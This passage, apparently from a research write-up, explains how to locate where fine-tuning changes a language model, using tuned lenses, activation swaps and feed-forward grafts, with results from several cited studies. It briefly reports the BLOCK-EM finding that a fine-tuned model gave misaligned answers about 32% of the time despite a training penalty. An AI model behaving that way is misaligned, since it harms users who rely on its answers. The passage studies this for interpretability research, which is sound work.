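| 17 | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.23) | 0.17 (0.05 to 0.29) | 0.13 | 0.03 |
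| 18 | 0.36 (0.24 to 0.48) | 0.44 (0.30 to 0.58) | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 19 | 0.49 (0.36 to 0.62) | 0.57 (0.42 to 0.72) | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.58 (0.44 to 0.72) | 0.66 (0.50 to 0.82) | 0.17 | 0.02 |

When either lens is applied to both models, it shows no meaningful difference between their hidden states until after layer 12. The separate lenses already give 0.09 nats at layer 12, twice their noise floor. That divergence therefore comes mostly from the translators, which are trained to match each model's final outputs, and those outputs differ. Someone with only the last two columns might place the onset too early.

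At layer 18, both state effects are clearly above the chosen size of 0.2, and they stay above it in later layers. At layer 16, both intervals lie entirely below 0.2, which rules out an effect that large, at least along the directions these lenses read. Layer 17 is undecided because its effects are greater than zero but the intervals include 0.2. The researcher should therefore report the onset as layer 17 or 18.

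Stated generally, a layer counts as an established difference if it meets these conditions:

- With one output head and identical input tokens, the state effect exceeds that of the sham by more than the threshold, and the whole simultaneous interval lies above it.
- Both lenses and all lens seeds agree on the sign and pass the threshold.
- The next two layers pass as well.
- The same code reports zero for a late-layer-only edit at every layer before the trained ones.

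The onset then lies after the last earlier layer at which the intervals rule out an effect of that size, and no later than the first layer that passes. If the intervals don't rule out such an effect at any earlier layer, the researcher has found only the earliest detectable difference. Requiring two further layers helps avoid mistaking a brief fluctuation for the onset, but it would also exclude an effect that later layers quickly erase.

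This rule is deliberately strict in requiring the lenses to agree, and it would reject the new direction in the two-coordinate model, where a state effect appears only under the edited lens. Such a layer is a candidate for the onset and is worth testing with an intervention on the hidden states, because the edited lens may decode a change that the base lens cannot.

No one appears to have validated an onset rule of this kind on a tuned lens. The late-layer-only edit is a partial test, because a rule that places its onset before layer 25 is wrong. A harder test would train only layers 10 to 12. The states can then start to differ at layer 10, but the preference may not reach a readable direction until much later.

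Even a correct onset applies only to the token position the researcher measured. For example, attention may have copied the preference to the answer position by layer 18 from the words "guaranteed payment", where the two models' hidden states had differed since layer 9. Repeating the comparison at the option tokens can reveal this earlier difference, but a lens at those tokens predicts the next word of the prompt rather than the answer, so the researcher may have to compare the hidden states directly.

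## Confirming a divergence by swapping activations and layers between models

A translator approximates a model's remaining layers with an affine map, so a researcher can check a lens result by running the real layers instead. In activation patching, the researcher copies hidden states from one model into the other at an intermediate layer, runs the receiving model's remaining layers, and measures how its final output changes.

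### The swap on the preference example

The code runs both models on the same token IDs and saves their hidden states after every layer. It then runs the base model again, replaces its hidden states after layer $\ell$ with the edited model's at every token position, and runs the base model's remaining layers to get an answer. Because every position is replaced, the result is a hybrid of the edited model's first $\ell$ layers and the base model's remaining layers.

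$Y_\ell(s, r)$ denotes the hybrid's log-odds of the payment over the gamble, averaged over both option orders. Model $s$ supplies the hidden states, model $r$ supplies the remaining layers, and all hybrids share one output head. The unmixed models give $Y(B,B) = 0$ and $Y(E,E) = 1.39$.

If the lenses correctly placed the onset at layer 17 or 18, $Y_{16}(E,B)$ should be close to zero and $Y_{20}(E,B)$ clearly positive. Moving the boundary up by one layer replaces one base layer with its edited version, so a jump at layer 18 means that fine-tuning's change to that layer matters, at least with edited layers below it and base layers above. As checks on the code, swapping a model's states for its own must change nothing, and swapping in the edited states after the last layer must give 1.39.

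A researcher can learn a good deal from a single boundary by swapping in both directions. The table shows four idealised results for a boundary after layer 20.

| Edited state, base layers | Base state, edited layers | What this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0 | Fine-tuning changed what layers 1 to 20 write, and the base model's later layers can already turn it into the preference |
| 0 | 1.39 | The change lies in layers 21 to 32 |
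| 0 | 0 | The preference needs changes on both sides of the boundary |
| 1.39 | 1.39 | The changes on either side are enough on their own |

Real results will usually fall between these. The interaction measures how far the two sides depend on each other:

$$Y(E,E) - Y(E,B) - Y(B,E) + Y(B,B)$$

It is zero in the first two rows, 1.39 in the third and −1.39 in the fourth.

Overwriting only some positions shows where in the prompt the models differ. Suppose that after layer 12, swapping the states at the words "guaranteed payment" changes the base model's answer, but swapping the state at the answer position does not. Then fine-tuning has changed how the model represents the option by that layer, but the difference has not yet reached the answer position, where the lens is applied.

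### What a swap adds to a lens reading

Applying both lenses to both models' hidden states estimates the same four quantities, with translators in place of the later layers. In the two-coordinate model the translators are perfect, so the swaps mostly reproduce the lens readings. The table gives the log-odds of A and splits the ignored-direction case in two, based on whether the base model's later layers respond to $h_2$.

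| What fine-tuning changes | Base model | Edited state, base layers | Base state, edited layers | Edited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a shift that later layers cancel | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Writes to $h_2$, which only the edited later layers use | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Writes to $h_2$, which the base later layers already use | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Changes only later layers | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |

A swap helps most in the third row. If $h_2$ did not vary during the base translator's training, the translator does not respond to it and shows no difference, but the base model's real layers do respond to it and reverse the answer.

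A reused lens approximates the base model's later layers, so putting the edited state into the base model can reproduce the lens's error. In the first row, the lens and this swap both give 4, although the two models give the same answer. Agreement between the lens and the swap shows that the translator approximates the base layers well, but not how the edited model uses the state. Only the reverse swap, which runs the edited layers, reveals the cancellation.

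### Layer sweeps on real models

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, ran such a sweep on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Using 80 pairs of responses from Anthropic's human-preference data, Chaudhury measured how much more probable the preferred response was than the other under each model. Putting the tuned model's states into the base model raised this margin, mostly in the middle layers, while the reverse swap had little effect. Chaudhury concludes that preference tuning acts through a narrow band of layers around layer 8.

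The pattern is odd, though. If the swap covers every position, swapping after the last layer gives the base model the tuned model's output, apart from any difference in the heads. A small effect in late layers would then mean that the two models barely differ on this measure, and that the middle-layer hybrids favour the preferred responses far more than the tuned model does. That looks more like a mismatch than a transferred preference. Swapping in Gaussian noise had almost no effect, which is evidence against generic damage but not against a more specific mismatch. Chaudhury also fitted a regression to predict the effect from the distance between the models' states. It selected layer 8 with a negative coefficient, so larger differences there went with smaller gains. The experiment used only one small pair of models and 80 examples, so the result is best treated as a demonstration of the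 method.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) swapped in the other direction, putting the base model's activations into a fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 32% of the time after LoRA training on financial text, despite a penalty at layer 20 intended to prevent this. The swap reduced the misbehaviour more at layers before layer 20 than at layer 20 or later, which suggests that much of it depended on the earlier layers' outputs.

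### Crossing lower and upper layers in five model families

Zhou's companion paper to *The Convergence Gap* has the most careful two-way swap. For each prompt, the base and instruction-tuned models generate text until their top predictions first differ. The text before that token is identical, so the models' hidden states can be compared position by position. Zhou then runs each model's lower-layer state through each model's late layers, which start about 60% of the way up. The score is the logit of the tuned model's token minus that of the base model's token.

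The main test used 600 prompts and five pairs of models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Replacing the base model's late layers with the tuned model's raised the score by 0.76 logits when the layers received the base model's state, and by 2.44 logits when they received the tuned model's state. The difference between these two effects, called the interaction, was 1.68 logits, and it was positive in all five families.

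Zhou describes the direct late-layer share as 31.1%, with a range from 19.5% to 44.3% across families. This is 0.76 as a share of 2.44. It would be easy to misread it as the late layers' share of the whole difference between the models, which was 4.99 logits. That total divides differently:

| Source of the difference | Logits | Share of 4.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned state read by the base late layers | 2.55 | 51% |
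| Tuned late layers reading the base state | 0.76 | 15% |
| Interaction | 1.68 | 34% |

About half of the difference is therefore already in the hidden state 60% of the way up the model, in a form that the base model's late layers can use. Testing only the tuned late layers on the tuned state would have made them appear responsible for 2.44 logits, most of which depends on what the lower layers supply.

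These figures come from selected tokens, since Zhou measured at the first disagreement, where the difference is large by construction. At later disagreements chosen at random, the interaction was 56% as large. On a separate set of mostly factual and reasoning questions, the tuned late layers lowered the score by 1.18 logits when given the base state, but the interaction was still positive, at 1.81. Zhou also ran the models on plain text without chat templates, which is not how people normally use the tuned versions.

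The split depends on what the fine-tuning taught. In OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics, the late layers raised the score on maths prompts by 3.43 logits when starting from the base model's state and 3.28 when starting from OpenMath2's own, so their effect depended little on changes in the lower layers. A narrowly trained preference for guaranteed payments could resemble either case. If it resembles OpenMath2, a common lens will correctly show a flat curve until the late layers.

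### Grafting late feed-forward blocks

A swap can also replace only part of each layer. In *The Convergence Gap*, Zhou swapped just the feed-forward blocks to find which layers make instruction-tuned models converge on their final prediction later. The swaps covered overlapping windows, each about 40% of the layers, and the text was kept fixed. Zhou measured the average divergence between the readouts in the last fifth of the layers and the hybrid model's own final prediction. The table shows the change in this divergence in nats, averaged over five model families.

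| Exchange | Early window | Middle window | Late window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned blocks into the base model | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.34 |
| Base blocks into the tuned model | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.51 |

The late window had the largest effect in both directions, and the signs were the same in every family. The sizes varied a lot, with the tuned blocks adding 0.61 nats in Gemma and 0.12 in Mistral. To test whether any disturbance near the output would have the same effect, Zhou replaced the late blocks' effect with random changes of matched size. The random changes added 0.003 nats, compared with 0.327 for the real blocks in the same experiment.

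A later audit weakens half of this result. Zhou reran the exchange on the same five families, using six windows of different widths and positions. The late tuned blocks raised the divergence by only 0.070 nats in the last fifth of the base model, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.189, though the effect was clearer within the edited layers, at 0.365. The reverse exchange still lowered the divergence, by 0.625, but base blocks from a window just before the late one also lowered it, by 0.384. The evidence that base blocks make a tuned model settle earlier is therefore fairly good, while the evidence that tuned blocks delay a base model is much weaker. Neither result points to a sharp boundary between layers, and Zhou claims only that the late window has the most influence of those tested.

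The grafts don't independently confirm a lens finding, because their outcome is also measured with the lens. An error in how the lens decodes late layers would affect both results. In the preference example, measuring the final log-odds of the payment instead would avoid this problem. The choice of outcome can change the conclusion, because the late blocks may affect when a model settles on a token but, on their own, hardly affect which token it outputs. In the four-cell study, tuned late feed-forward updates alone added only 0.004 logits to the tuned token's lead when the base model supplied the lower-layer state.

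Zhou ran one behavioural test, on Gemma, the family in which the tuned blocks had the largest effect on the base model. With base blocks in its late layers, the tuned model lost 94.7% of blind comparisons with the unmodified version on prompts that test its manner as an assistant. Its accuracy on a small set of multiple-choice questions fell only from 52% to 48%. Putting base blocks in the early layers instead left its assistant score almost unchanged.

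### Separating transferred information from disruption

The hybrid was never trained as a whole, so its upper layers receive states unlike those they received in training and may produce a different answer for reasons unrelated to the preference. A control is therefore essential. The best one is a swap between the same two models that doesn't transfer the information being tested.

Dalton used this design to test whether Olmo-3's supervised and final checkpoints represent carries in the same way. One checkpoint supplies the hidden states for the eight tokens before a digit's calculation, and the second checkpoint processes them with its remaining layers. In the test swap, the states come from a problem with the opposite carry, while in the control swap they come from the same problem that the second checkpoint is solving. The effect is the difference between the results of the two swaps,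 so any disturbance caused merely by crossing checkpoints should largely cancel.

On 15 pairs of problems with naturally written reasoning, the swap moved the target digit in the expected direction by 0.21 to 0.38 nats at layer 27 for all four combinations of writer and reader. The interaction was −0.025 nats, with an interval from −0.084 to 0.030. On its own, this would suggest that the final checkpoint reads the supervised checkpoint's carries just as well as its own.

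But the method had already failed a more controlled check. On 64 constructed pairs, where each checkpoint read its own states, the average effects were −0.006 and −0.016 nats, and the swap favoured the expected digit in only 42% of cases. An interaction near zero means little if the swap doesn't reliably transfer a carry. Dalton had also picked the layers and the number of tokens by screening 93 combinations on 16 problems, which makes a lucky choice likely. He calls the natural-text result exploratory. It also compares two post-trained checkpoints, so it doesn't test the step from the base model to the supervised one or contradict Zhou's positive interaction.

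Dalton's control can be applied to the preference example by swapping states at the answer position. The researcher runs the base model on a prompt that lists the payment as option A, inserting the edited model's state from the same prompt in one run and from the version with the options reversed in another. Both states come from the edited model, so the mismatch is about the same, and the difference between the results shows whether the base model can use the edited model's choice. This doesn't measure how much fine-tuning added to the preference, because both states contain the trained preference. To measure that, the researcher can insert the sham fine-tune's state from the same prompt and subtract its effect, since that state is also foreign to the base model but lacks the trained preference.

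Other checks help detect a broken hybrid. Zhou mixed the two models' states in varying proportions and found that the interaction grew smoothly, whereas a receiver that breaks down might change abruptly. Random patches of matched size produced 0.31 times the effect of the real patch, so a researcher should subtract the random effect instead of assuming it is zero.

An affine map fitted between the two models' states to restore the output can also remove the change under study, just as a retrained translator can. Belrose and colleagues point out that such maps can join the lower layers of one independently trained network to the upper layers of another with little loss, and they describe the tuned lens as a similar join within one model.

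### Repeating the tuned lens's causal tests for a reused lens

Swaps test whether a difference between models matters, but not whether the lens relies on the features that the edited model uses. Belrose and colleagues' erasure experiment does test this, but they ran it only on the model the lens was trained on. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they found a rank correlation of 0.89 between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model's own later layers. Fine-tuning may have changed those later layers, so the correlation has to be measured again with the old translators and the edited model's hidden states and output.

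In the two-coordinate model, if fine-tuning changes only later layers, the reused lens computes $2h_1$ and the edited model computes $-2h_1$. If the average of $h_1$ is zero, erasing $h_1$ moves the lens's probability of A from 0.88 to 0.5 and the model's from 0.12 to 0.5. The influence is 0.33 nats in both cases, so the lens passes the influence test perfectly even though it predicts the wrong answer. The stimulus-response test would catch the error because it checks whether the two predictions move the same way.

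A direction that doesn't affect the lens, such as $h_2$, is harder to find, because Belrose and colleagues search for the directions that affect the lens most. In Pythia 410M they found no direction that affected the lens but not the model. The reverse occurred to a small extent, since even the directions with the least influence on the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. For a reused lens, the researcher should therefore also search for the directions that most affect the edited model, erase them from the hidden state, and check whether the lens's output changes. The search is slow, but it only has to cover the layers near the suspected onset.

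Neither test detects the shift that later layers cancel. The lens computes $2h_1$ and the edited model computes $2h_1 - 2$, so any change to $h_1$ moves both log-odds by the same amount, and the lens still gives 4 where the model gives 2. These interventions compare changes, which a constant error does not affect. Comparing the lens readout with the edited model's final output reveals the error.
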